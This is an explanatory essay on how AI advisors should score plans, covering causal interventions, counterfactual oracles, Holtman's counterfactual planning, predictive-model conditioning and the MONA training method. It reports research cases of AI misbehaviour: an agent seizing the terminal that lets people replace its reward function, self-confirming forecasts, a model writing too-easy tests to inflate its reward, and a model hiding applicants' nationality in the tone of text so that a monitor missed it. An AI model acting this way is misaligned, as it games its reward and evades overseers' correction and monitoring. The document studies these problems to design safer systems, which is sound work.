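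If the advisor assumes that the executors don't know the purpose, it has to spell out what to do in every such case. The plan becomes longer but relies less on good guesses. The assumption is dangerous, though, when people would reject the purpose. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong expects an efficient plan to consist of steps such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician or, most likely, typing a sequence of commands. None of these steps reveals where the plan leads. Executors who don't know the purpose will complete them without objecting, so a designer who wants their objections to count has to let them know what the plan is for.

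Knowing where a plan came from can change how carefully people check it. The doctors who relied on a model's wrong answers might have been more suspicious of the same answers from a stranger. A firm that believes its own chief engineer drew up the plan may behave differently from one that knows an AI system did. It can also matter whether the executors chose the plan or were assigned it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding, which can be exclusive or supplemented and can last for weeks or months. Mothers assigned to start breastfeeding may continue for a different length of time from mothers who chose to start, so their babies' weights at three months may also differ.

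If the executors see the advisor's forecast, they may act on it in a way that makes it wrong. Suppose the firm runs a load test only if the advisor puts the chance of success below 85%. With the test the chance is 90%, and without it 80%. If the advisor announces a figure below 85%, the firm runs the test and the true chance is 90%. Otherwise the firm skips the test and the true chance is 80%. Either way, the announced figure is wrong. The advisor can avoid this by assuming that the executors see the instructions but not the forecast, but then the score may not fit a real firm that sees both. Where possible, writing the load test into the plan is a better solution.

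Executors can't always check a forecast, even if they see it. Yudkowsky imagines a planning system that predicts a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. An engineer can recalculate the load on an arch, but nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted, so anyone who makes it has to trust the prediction.

Executors may also learn as they work. If the firm expects rock under the bank and finds clay, it could follow the plan and build on clay, or drive deeper piles. It could also abandon the arch and build a timber bridge, but the steel plan would then get credit for a timber bridge. Complete freedom to revise would make the scores useless, because if the AI system could replace any plan with the best one it knew, every plan would score about 103, even a plan to repaint the ferry. A rule like the one Si and colleagues set for research ideas could let the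 firm change the foundations but not the type of bridge.

### The power to stop

Armstrong argued that the search selects for plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late, because plans that people would halt score badly. This applies to S_exec as well as S_rec whenever the imagined executors are real people with their usual power to stop, so a designer who switches to S_exec can still reward such plans.

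Suppose the road to the steel arch has to run through the village chapel and, ignoring construction faults, a finished bridge saves 100 hours. If the plan has the villagers demolish the chapel first, they are 80% likely to refuse and go back to the ferry, so the plan scores 0.2 · 100 + 0.8 · 0 = 20. If the plan leaves the chapel until last, they have already paid for an arch and are only 20% likely to refuse, but a refusal leaves a useless bridge in the ferry's path. The plan then scores 0.8 · 100 + 0.2 · (−50) = 70. Postponing the bad news adds 50 points, although both versions, if completed, end with the same bridge and no chapel.

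Like the chance of adoption, the power to stop counts against openly terrible plans but not against well-disguised ones.

If the executors can't stop, the order no longer matters. Both versions score 100, and the advisor gains nothing by hiding the chapel. The drawback is that the advisor also sees no value in chances to turn back. In the engineering firm example, the steel arch has a 10% chance of failing. Suppose an inspection of the foundations would catch every fault in time, reducing the loss from 50 hours to 10, and would take the equivalent of 2 hours a week.

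| | Firm can't stop | Firm can stop after a failed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Steel arch without inspection | 85 | 85 |
| Steel arch with inspection | 83 | 87 |

An advisor that imagines nothing can stop the people carrying out the plan would remove the inspection as a waste of money. The real builders could then have a fault and no inspection scheduled to look for it.

The designer can avoid some of these problems by writing the permitted reasons for stopping into the plan. The imagined firm halts if the foundations fail inspection and otherwise carries on, which gives 87. Hiding the chapel still earns nothing, because distress about a chapel isn't on the list. The weakness of this solution is that the list contains only the reasons somebody thought of in advance.

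None of these assumptions should take away the real villagers' power to stop. Even if the score doesn't account for that power, they can still halt the work over the chapel or for a reason no one foresaw. The advisor could help by showing what the village would be left with if it stopped after each stage. But the advisor should leave those figures out of the score if the designer doesn't want to reward plans for making people reluctant to quit.

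### Averaging over executors

Epidemiologists have a similar dispute about vague treatments. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticised studies that estimate the effect of obesity on mortality without specifying how people would come to have a particular body mass index (BMI). Different methods may affect mortality differently, even if they bring the same person to the same BMI. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which opposes their view, mentions exercise and liposuction as two such methods. It also quotes their complaint that the outcome of being "assigned to a BMI of 20" is too vague. "If the village had a steel arch" is vague in the same way, since the firm's arch and the villagers' arch are likely to fare differently.

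Judea Pearl, who developed the do() notation, disagreed in a 2018 reply with the same main title, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* He argues that the effect of a state such as obesity has its own meaning, whatever causes the state. He points out that no law or campaign can stop people smoking, but researchers still want to know what smoking does to the body. In his view, that effect is a stable biological fact that holds across cultures and helps in judging many policies.

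This supports scoring plans with one standard executor, such as a competent firm, because the result can then be adjusted for other villages. But the executor still has to be specified. Pearl accepts that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", produces a range of values unless someone adds further assumptions. So on his view too, "somebody builds the arch" is worth −5 to 97.

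VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, show how to calculate with such a range. They describe each outcome by both the treatment and its version. If the treatment is surgery, for example, the versions are the surgeons. If S_exec(p, k) is the value of plan p when executor k carries it out, and P(k) is the share of cases that executor k would handle, the average is

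S_exec(p) = Σ P(k) · S_exec(p, k),

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the executors.

The average is useful to people who can't choose their executor, such as a patient who has to accept whichever surgeon is free. It also suits a health service, because the best surgeon can't perform every operation. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* treats donated livers of different quality as versions of one transplant, while going without a transplant has only one version. Similarly, the village's fallback of keeping the ferry is the same whoever would have built the bridge, so the choice of executor affects V(p) but not V0.

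The weights have to describe who would carry out the plan if everyone in question adopted it. In a numerical example by VanderWeele and Hernán, patients have a 50% chance of a good outcome without surgery, 70% with the first surgeon and 90% with the second. If everybody had surgery, the first surgeon would treat 57% and the second 43%, so the average would be 0.57 · 0.7 + 0.43 · 0.9 = 0.786, a gain of 0.286. But people's health plans affect both whether they have surgery and who performs it. The first surgeon treats 64.5% of the patients who actually have surgery, so comparing them with everyone else gives a gain of only 0.271. An advisor that learned about steel arches from the towns that already have them could instead overestimate the gain, if those towns were mostly rich enough to hire good firms.

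Even a correct average applies only to a given mix of executors. Suppose the advisor writes to many villages, some of which will hire the firm while others will build for themselves. If 30% build for themselves, steel averages 58 and timber 46.4. If 70% do, steel averages 22 and timber 41.6. Steel has the higher average as long as fewer than about 45% of villages do their own building. A village that already knows who will do the work should use its own row of the table instead of the average.

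Sometimes the designer has to choose the mix. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. In one version of the question, inactive people would exercise for exactly 30 minutes. In another, each would exercise for an amount of time drawn at random from similar people who already did 30 minutes or more. For villages that have never built anything, the designer could similarly assume either a builder who only just meets the required standard or one picked at random from those that similar villages have used.

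The choice doesn't matter if all the versions have the same effect. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes this condition, called consistency, as requiring that the equipment, clinician or workflow doesn't affect the patient's outcome. The timber bridge meets this condition for the firm and the AI system, because both score 50, but the steel arch doesn't. VanderWeele and Hernán add that the version may matter for one outcome but not another. Who builds the arch doesn't affect how far people drive once it is open, but it may greatly affect how long the arch lasts.

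### Specifying an executor for the bridge

A designer can remove most of the vagueness by answering these questions before the advisor scores any plans. The answers here suit a village that can afford the engineering firm.

| Question | Answer for the bridge |
|---|---|
| Who carries out the plan, and with what tools? | The engineering firm, with equipment it can rent locally |
| If there are several possible executors, what is the mix? | Only this firm, so no average |
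| Do they follow every instruction? | Yes, as well as their skill allows |
| Who else is obedient? | Nobody; landowners and officials react as usual, and the plan may not deceive them |
| Do they know the purpose? | Yes, including the weight of the lorries |
| Do they know the source? | Yes, they know that an AI system wrote the plan |
| Do they see the predicted results? | They see the load limits but not the score |
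| What may they change as they learn? | The foundations, but not the type of bridge |
| When may they stop? | After a failed inspection of the foundations |

Under these assumptions, and with no chapel in the way, the steel arch scores 87 and the timber bridge scores 50. If the firm turns out to be too expensive, the advisor has to change its answer about who carries out the plan and score the plans again. If it assumed that the villagers would build the bridge, with their usual lapses rather than perfect obedience, it would recommend the timber bridge.

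## Which causal intervention puts the plan into effect in the model?

Once a designer has chosen an executor, the advisor still needs an intervention that puts the plan into effect in its model. It can simulate sending the memo, the memo's readers adopting the plan, or people carrying out the steps. The same plan can score very differently under these three interventions.

Whenever a storm is coming, a riverside town of 1,000 people has to decide whether to evacuate. One storm in five is severe. The advisor's plan is to bus everyone out in every storm, and U is the number of residents unhurt the next morning.

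| | Everyone leaves | Nobody leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storm | 900 | 600 |
| Ordinary storm | 990 | 1,000 |

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. For the town, the main chain is

message → council's beliefs → decision to adopt → actions → outcome.

Arrows run from the circumstances (how bad the storm is) to the council's beliefs and to the outcome, because the council can see the river rising and a severe flood hurts people whatever the council does. Another arrow runs directly from the message to the outcome, because news of the memo spreads, some residents panic and drive off on their own, and 10 of them get hurt whatever the council decides.

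Without a memo, the council orders an evacuation in half of severe storms and never in ordinary ones. With the memo, it orders one in 80% of severe storms and 50% of ordinary ones. Half of its orders fail because there are too few drivers, and then everybody stays.

### Four values for one plan

The advisor can calculate four different expected values for the evacuation plan:

- **Intervene on the message.** The advisor sends the memo in every storm, and the town reacts as it normally would. This is S_rec.
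- **Intervene on the decision.** The council orders an evacuation in every storm, whatever it believes, but half the orders still fail.
- **Intervene on the actions.** Everyone leaves in every storm. This is S_exec.
- **Condition on the actions.** The advisor changes nothing and looks only at past storms in which everyone left. These were all severe, because before the advisor arrived the council never evacuated in an ordinary storm.

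| | Severe storm | Ordinary storm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the message | 710 | 987.5 | 932 |
| Intervene on the decision | 750 | 995 | 946 |
| Intervene on the actions | 900 | 990 | 972 |
| Condition on the actions | 900 | no cases | 900 |

The average would be 920 if nobody ever left, and 935 if the advisor stayed silent and the council kept to its habits. So carrying out the plan would be much better than doing nothing, but sending the memo would be slightly worse than staying silent.

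Conditioning gives the most misleading figure. In the town's records, 900 residents were unhurt after an evacuation and about 937 after a storm in which people stayed. Evacuating looks harmful because the council had saved it for the worst storms, but it keeps 300 more people unhurt when a storm is severe. Records like these can make other effective emergency plans look harmful too.

### What each intervention holds fixed

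Setting the actions leaves open whether anyone has read the memo. If people have read it, the panicking drivers still get hurt and the score is 962 instead of 972. The advisor could then raise the score by changing the wording. To prevent this, the designer has to set the message too:

S_exec(p) = E[U | do(actions = p, message = blank)].

The imagined residents still need to know where to go, so the designer can give them a standard order that lists only the steps.

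Setting the decision keeps the shortage of drivers in the model, so the score rises from 946 to 972 if the advisor adds a step that hires enough drivers. Setting the actions gives 972 with or without that step, because it assumes the drivers turn up. Setting the decision is therefore useful when the reader can order a plan but can't guarantee that others will carry it out. It doesn't reward a plan for persuading the council, though it can still reward one for persuading the drivers.

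Other people may also change their behaviour because of the plan. Suppose a village shares the town's only bridge. If the villagers learn that the town now evacuates in every storm, they leave early too, the bridge jams, and 15 more townspeople get hurt, so the score falls from 972 to 957. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions by when they take place. A post-policy intervention comes after everyone has settled on how to behave, so the villagers keep to their habits and the score is 972. A pre-policy intervention comes earlier, so they adapt and the score is 957. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to situations where each person sees only some of the interventions, such as when the bus company knows about the plan but the villagers don't.

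A town that will use the plan for years needs the pre-policy figure, because the villagers will notice the plan. But a plan in which the council misleads the village about its intentions would avoid the jam and score 972 again on that measure, so the designer would have to rule out such deception separately.

The advisor also has to know whether the plan fixes the actions in advance. The buses could leave in every storm, or only when the river passes a mark on the bridge. In the second case, the intervention replaces the council's usual way of deciding with a rule that still responds to the river. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* allows this kind of intervention, since a variable's new rule can depend on different things from the old one. Under the river rule, residents stay at home in ordinary storms and the plan scores 0.2 · 900 + 0.8 · 1,000 = 980.

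The intervention can instead set only the first step and let people behave normally afterwards. Suppose that in severe storms some families go back for their pets, and 100 more people get hurt. The score is then 952. Setting every step keeps the families away and gives 972, but that score leaves out how hard it would be to make them stay away.

### Path-specific effects

The memo affects the outcome through the council and through panic. A path-specific effect is the part of a change that travels along chosen arrows. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a definition by Pearl, which works as follows:

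1. Choose a reference value for the variable that will change. For the memo, this could be silence.
2. Work out what every other variable would be under the reference value.
3. Make the change and let it pass along the chosen arrows. Along all other arrows, pass on the values from step 2.

The memo's effect through the council is the change in the result when the council reacts to the memo but the residents behave as if there were none. The result is 942, compared with 935 under silence, so this effect is +7. Panic contributes −10, which makes the total effect −3.

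Farquhar and colleagues use such effects to change what an AI agent has a reason to influence. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since a designer who wanted to penalise bad influence on them would first have to decide what people ought to believe.

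Their alternative is to reward only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part. If Z is the delicate part, x is the agent's action and x₀ is a default action, the agent maximises

E[U(x, Z(x₀))].

This is the expected value of the outcome if the agent does x but Z takes the value it would have had under x₀. According to a theorem from earlier work, an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that variable, to its reward. In the modified model, no such path goes through Z.

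In the simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

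The other test simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. An ordinary system gradually encouraged predictable tastes. When Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate, users' tastes drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes somewhat. The method removes the system's incentive to influence people, but the system still influences them. The method is safe only if this unintended influence does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability and consider hard to prove.

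An advisor's designer also has to decide what to treat as delicate. If the residents' fear is delicate, the memo scores 942 instead of 932, and alarming language can no longer raise or lower the score. Treating the hospital staff's fear as delicate would lower the score of the hospital advisor's false alarm about inspectors from 90 to 20, because the alarm worked only by frightening the staff.

Treating the council's beliefs as delicate is harder. If the designer holds them at what they would have been without a memo, the council behaves as if it had read nothing, and every plan has the same effect through the council. Only the direct arrow from the message remains, so the advisor would pick whichever memo had the best side effects. Recommending articles doesn't lead to this problem because users can click on something they already like, whereas advice works by changing what somebody believes.

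The designer can avoid this by treating the plan and its wording as separate variables. The plan can then affect the council's beliefs, while the wording stays fixed at a dull standard text. The score then accounts for the council's likely refusal without rewarding persuasive prose, much as the fixed adoption estimate does, but it still favours popular plans. To avoid that too, the designer can leave the council out and set the actions directly.

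Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. The town could test the route through the council by showing the council one memo and keeping it secret from the residents. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't identify these effects over several steps without further assumptions. For a year of memos, each affecting how the council reads the next, the advisor would have to rely on a simulation.

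A simpler way to deal with a series of memos is to score each one separately. *MONA* (*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, 2025) applies the same test for paths to a training method of this kind, and proves that the agent has an incentive to control the current state and reward but not later ones. An advisor trained this way would have no reason to write today's memo so that the council trusts next month's.

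### Planning in a deliberately different world

A designer can change the world in which the agent plans instead of removing particular effects from the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes agents that use what they have learned to build a planning world that deliberately differs from the real one. The agent finds the best action in the planning world, then performs it in the real world.

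In one of Holtman's designs, people can use a terminal to replace the agent's reward function if it turns out to be mistaken. Suppose the agent can either earn 10 points by making paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that awards a huge number of points at every later step. An agent with an accurate model of the terminal will take control of it. Holtman redraws the arrows in the causal diagram so that, in the planning world, the current reward function is used to score all future steps. Taking over the terminal would then only waste a step. The terminal still works in the real world, so people can use it to correct the agent.

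Holtman calls the agent indifferent to the terminal's future signal, because its expected score in the planning world is the same whatever the signal is. But the agent is indifferent only to the signal, so it might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. The changes can also make the people in the planning world behave oddly. Holtman describes an earlier simulation in which they attacked the agent because they had no working terminal, and these attacks affected the real agent's behaviour in unexpected ways.

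The town's advisor could use a planning world like this:

1. It learns from records how storms, buses and people behave.
2. It makes a copy of this model in which nobody receives a memo.
3. It removes the arrow from the council's decision to the actions, and lets the plan determine the actions.
4. It searches for the plan with the best outcome in the copy.
5. It prints that plan for the real council, which can refuse it.

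Because people in the copy receive no memo, the advisor can't improve a plan's score by frightening or flattering them. The real memo may still frighten or flatter people, so its wording needs a separate standard.

Holtman also designs a question-answering system whose planning world always shows people a blank screen, so an answer can't earn a better score by causing people to make it come true. Hiding some answers from real people during training serves a similar purpose. But real people do see the answers in Holtman's system, so the records contain no blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests using occasions when people read the answer to a different question, which gave them as little information about this one as a blank screen would.

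The evacuation plan has a similar gap because the town has never evacuated in an ordinary storm. The 990 in the table therefore has to come from general knowledge about buses and traffic, and it accounts for 792 of the plan's 972 points. The blank message can also distort the result. If it leaves the imagined residents boarding buses with no explanation, they might panic in a way that real residents with instructions would not, which is another reason to give them the standard order.

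### Asking a predictive model

A language model has no labelled causal arrows for a user to remove, so the obvious way to use it to evaluate a plan is to describe a world where people have carried out the plan and have the model predict what happens next. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines this approach for models that predict observations such as text or images. Such a model will infer what probably led to the observations in the prompt, which affects its prediction. For example, if a prompt reports that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that has little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while a model that has information that he grew up there might infer that he is leaving because of an earthquake.

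If a prompt reports that the whole town left by bus last night, the model will similarly infer a severe flood and predict about 900 unhurt. The user could add that the river stayed low, but the model would then infer another reason for 1,000 people to leave. A gas leak might be more likely than a council that evacuates in ordinary storms. If the user also ruled out a leak, the model would infer the next most likely reason, which could change the outcome differently.

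When a plan is unusual, the most likely explanation for the observations may be that they are not genuine. The model might treat the report as fiction, or as a prompt written to get an answer. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a third possibility, that a deceptive AI system produced the observations. If the model gives this a probability of one in a million, and the town would carry out the plan one time in 10,000, deception accounts for about 1% of the cases that match the prompt. That share rises to 91% if the town would carry out the plan only one time in 10 million. The model would then mostly be predicting what a deceptive system would show its readers.

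Very good plans can raise the same suspicion. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 probably came from human players, while one in 2022 almost certainly came from a computer. A prompt describing a brilliant evacuation could likewise lead the model to predict that an AI system runs the town.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest using random numbers to predict a world where people ignore the predictor. People commit in advance to ignoring its output if a random number generator produces a certain number, and the prompt then reports that number. The same method could be applied to plans. If the council had promised to evacuate whenever the generator produced a 7, the 7 would explain the evacuation without revealing anything about the river, as random assignment does for treatment in a trial. Conditioning on the 7 would give 972, the same as intervening on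 the actions, provided that people kept the promise and nobody reacted to the draw itself.

This remedy is limited because a prompt can report only that people saw a 7, and the model may treat that as evidence that somebody rigged the generator. The remedy also fails if the model predicts that the council wouldn't make such a promise or would break it, which is most likely for plans that the council would normally refuse.

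A more recent proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and lets users ask about interventions. It distinguishes "the town evacuated" from "somebody reported that the town evacuated", so a user can ask about the event and not just about reports of it. The user still needs an intervention to remove the inference about the flood. The system also treats its own published answers as interventions, so users can ask what would follow from publishing an answer, but the developers don't reward the system for those effects during training.

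A predictor of this kind could calculate both S_exec and S_rec. In Bengio and colleagues' safety check, the surrounding software withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too far above the odds if nothing were published. For the evacuation memo, a similar check would compare 932 with 935 and could stop the memo even though the plan is good. If the advisor then tried new memos until one passed, it would again be searching over wording.

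The design is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for separating facts from reports but don't provide a complete algorithm, and their safety proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves.

### Plans that nobody would carry out

Suppose the advisor considers moving the whole town uphill permanently and knows the residents would never agree. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong worries that an AI that knows people won't implement a plan is free to give that plan random descriptions and properties.

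The problem is easiest to see in formal logic, where "if the town moves, then X" is true whenever the town doesn't move, whatever X is. If the advisor has proved that the town will stay, it can also prove that moving would save everyone and that moving would kill everyone. Armstrong compares his worry to the spurious proofs that arise in updateless decision theory, an approach to choice in which a program may reason about its own decisions.

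Conditioning doesn't help, because E[U | the town moves] is undefined if the model gives the move zero probability. If the probability is tiny instead, the average exists but may mostly reflect cases where the town moves for strange reasons. S_rec does give a definite answer, but with a = 0, the simple formula assigns the same value, V0, to every plan that people are certain to refuse, good or bad.

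An explicit intervention solves this part of the problem by replacing whatever normally determines the residents' actions, including their refusal, with the steps of the plan. The advisor can then work out the consequences from facts such as how high the river rises. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the residents would have moved, so that probability can be zero. The intervention also rules out the contradictory proofs, because they start from the premise that the town doesn't move, and in the edited model it does.

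Armstrong also suggests that the AI might keep predicting how people will react to its list of plans and changing the list to match. The only stable list might then contain a single plan so seductive that people feel compelled to choose it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar problem with forecasts. Several predictions may each be correct if the system makes them, so in effect the system chooses which one comes true. Blanking the message removes this loop from the execution score, because nobody in the model reads the list or the forecast.

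The intervention does not ensure that the prediction is accurate. Two models can fit all the town's records equally well, yet one predicts that an evacuation in an ordinary storm would leave 990 people unhurt and the other predicts 400. The plan to evacuate in every storm would score 972 under the first model and 500 under the second. The town would find out which model was right if it tried the plan, but if everybody refuses the plan, an error in its score can last indefinitely.

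How serious this is depends on how much the advisor knows about each part of the plan. Nobody has moved this town, but engineers can calculate flood levels on a hillside, and other communities have relocated. It is much harder to predict how 1,000 people would live after doing something they would never have agreed to. An intervention on their actions leaves their earlier beliefs unchanged, so they arrive uphill still wanting to live by the river. If the intervention covers only the move, they may move straight back. If it also covers everything they do afterwards, the plan may score well only because they can't leave in the model.

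Armstrong's worry about descriptions needs a separate remedy, because an advisor can score a plan soundly and still describe it misleadingly. The designer could require the advisor to state each predicted outcome in terms people can check, such as the number of homes above the flood line. The advisor should also mark any forecast not based on a comparable case. For the move uphill, that would include most forecasts about what happens after the first night.

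## How can a system learn to score plans by their execution?

To score plans by their execution, an advisor has to predict what would happen if somebody carried them out. If it learns by recommending plans, recording the results and adjusting its predictions to fit, its data will mix the effect of the plan with the effect of the recommendation. This is because the results come from plans that the advisor recommended and somebody chose to follow.

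In the trial with 200 hospitals, for example, the washbasins' execution score was 60, but the hospitals that received the memo prevented 40 infections on average, and the adopters prevented 66. An advisor that learns from either average learns the wrong execution score. Learning from the adopters also gives it a reason to adjust the memo's wording. If a more technical memo put off every badly run hospital, the remaining adopters would prevent 70 infections on average, and the advisor would seem to have found a better plan even though only the set of adopters had changed.

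### The counterfactual oracle

Stuart Armstrong summarises one way to separate the two effects in his 2019 post *Contest*, which offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still influence the world through its answers, so if its designers reward accurate forecasts, it can gain by making forecasts that bring themselves about. A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each episode has these steps:

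1. Someone asks for a forecast of a quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o, which nobody can see yet.
3. A random device determines whether an event E, the erasure, occurs. The chance might be 1 in 100, and the answer has no influence on it.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. At the end of the episode, software measures F and gives the oracle a score S(F, o), which is higher the closer o is to F.
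5. If E does not occur, people read the answer and the oracle gets 0, whatever happens next.

The reward is I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E]. The oracle can't change P(E), so it can only improve its expected score in the erased episodes. Suppose S is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². The expected squared error in those episodes is

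E[(F − o)² | E] = Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)².

The variance, Var(F | E), measures how much F varies across erased episodes. The oracle can't reduce it, because F can't respond to an answer that nobody reads. The other term is zero when o = E[F | E], so the best answer is the average value of F over erased episodes. The oracle gains nothing by frightening or flattering people, because nobody reads its answers in the episodes that are scored.

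The erasure has to be random for this to work. If staff hid answers only in quiet weeks, the oracle would learn to predict what happens in quiet weeks. The oracle must also receive its whole reward by the end of the episode, as *Contest* specifies. Otherwise, it might use one answer to make a later question easier.

### Self-confirming forecasts

A simulation with 26 imaginary companies illustrates the difference between hidden and published forecasts. The oracle forecasts each company's profit, and publishing the forecast changes the profit. If b is what the company would earn without a forecast, its profit after people read the forecast o is

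0.7 · b + 0.6 · o.

For a company with b = 6, a forecast of 6 is exactly right if nobody reads it. If people do read it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low.

A forecaster that learned from its published forecasts would raise its figure to correct the error. But publishing 7.8 leads to a profit of 8.88, and publishing 8.88 leads to about 9.53. The forecast equals the profit only when o = 4.2 + 0.6 · o, which gives o = 10.5. This self-confirming forecast is the best answer for an oracle whose reward depends on published forecasts. The best answer for a counterfactual oracle is 6.

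Both answers are truthful. The forecast of 10.5 is accurate, and in this example it makes the company richer, but the same reward would also favour a forecast of disaster that caused the disaster. The counterfactual oracle's 6 describes a world where nobody has read it, so people who took it as a prediction of what the company would now earn would be wrong.

### Carrying out the plan in hidden episodes

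Hiding the answer does not by itself produce an execution score. Suppose the hospital asks how many infections it will prevent if it rebuilds the ventilation, and a random device hides the answer. The hospital continues its hygiene campaign and prevents 20 infections, as it would have if it had asked about washbasins or a new boardroom. The oracle would learn only the outcome without advice, which here is the fallback value V0.

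A system can learn an execution score only if people carry out the plan in the hidden episodes. For example, doctors who want to know how well a treatment works have to commit to giving it whenever the erasure hides the oracle's forecast. The oracle's best answer is then the execution score, because people carry out the plan without having read anything from the oracle. A commenter on *Contest* proposed a similar method for actions in general. A committee would ask the oracle what would happen if the committee took each of several actions next. After an erasure, people would take the action asked about and record the consequences or score them numerically. The committee could then compare the oracle's forecasts for the different actions.

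In this arrangement, someone other than the oracle has to propose the plan before the oracle makes its forecast. If the plan were part of the hidden answer, people couldn't carry it out without reading it.

Hidden episodes burden the people involved. If the chance of erasure is 1% and a health ministry asks 1,000 questions a year, about ten hospitals a year have to carry out a plan without seeing its forecast, even if they would normally have refused. Reducing the chance to 0.1% leaves about one such hospital a year, but the oracle then learns very slowly. Some plans, such as closing a hospital to see what happens, are too harmful to test at all, so the oracle would have to extrapolate from milder ones. People whose answers are erased also lose the help they asked for. Another commenter on *Contest* suggested compensating them through "erasure insurance", which would be cheap if erasures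 were rare.

People who lose an answer will want to ask again, which undermines the method. Suppose the company with b = 6 may ask once more after an erasure. The best answer to the repeated question is 6, and people will almost certainly read it, so the profit will be about 7.8. The best first answer is therefore 7.8. If the company may ask twice more, the best first answer is about 8.9, and with no limit it rises to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast. The ministry therefore has to refuse repeated questions until the episode is over. For oracles that forecast N days ahead, the commenter who suggested the insurance proposed that everyone stop using oracles for N days after an erasure.

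### Funding a suggested project beside a random one

An oracle can also choose the plan if people commit to carrying out whatever it chooses. *Contest* gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund with the help of a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to pick its answer from a limited list. The oracle names team A, and the funders choose team B at random. After funding both for a year, the funders reward the oracle if they judge that A did better.

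A choice from a million names conveys about 20 bits, which leaves little room for persuasive prose. The funders have already promised to fund team A, so arguments in its favour couldn't raise its probability of adoption anyway. Comparing team A with a random team removes the effect of anything that helps or harms every project that year.

This comes close to training on the execution score, with the funded team as the executor. But the team may work differently if it knows that the oracle chose it, and the judges may rate it more generously. Rewarding a win also differs from rewarding value. Suppose the random project is worth 4. A steady project that is always worth 5 beats it every time. A risky project has a 40% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its execution score is 40, but it beats the random project only 40% of the time, so the oracle would name the steady project.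 The funders could correct this by setting the oracle's reward to the difference in value between A and B.

In the counterfactual version, the funders promise to choose both teams at random if they don't see the oracle's answer. They then ask the oracle which team it expects to beat the others most consistently. When the answer is hidden, nobody knows which team the oracle favours, so its answer can't influence the teams or the judges. But a random draw would pick the oracle's favourite as team A only once in a million episodes, so there is little evidence about any one team, and the oracle has to learn what makes projects succeed in general.

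### Rewarding foresight instead of results

All these methods wait for results, which can take years and can reward harmful plans if people measure the results badly. *MONA*, the method described earlier as a way to score each memo separately, uses an overseer's forecast instead. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise its immediate reward plus all later rewards. Under MONA, it learns to choose the step with the highest

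r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received rewards for writing correct tests and passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The same model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better programs.

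In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model ignored nationality when trained with MONA, but with ordinary reinforcement learning it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor failed to notice.

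An advisor trained this way learns the overseer's forecast of whichever score the overseer has in mind. The reward approximates S_exec if the overseer judges what would happen if the plan were carried out, and S_rec if the overseer judges what would follow from sending the memo. *MONA* lists six ways to produce the approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe, and they imply different executors.

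| What the approval is based on | Who completes the task |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish | The overseer, in the forecast |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The agent, in the forecast |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes one of these forecasts | The overseer or the agent, in the forecast |
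| The overseer finishes the task and observes the result | The overseer, in a simulator or in reality |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent, in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The agent, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the experiments described so far, approval was based on the overseer's prediction of how useful a step would be if the agent continued. The researchers also tried basing it on results. A frozen model decided each loan application after reading its summary, and the approval depended on how good that decision was. The agent went back to conveying nationality through its tone, because this influenced the frozen model. An advisor could learn to influence a simulated hospital board in the same way, which is another reason to show the imagined executor only a standard order.

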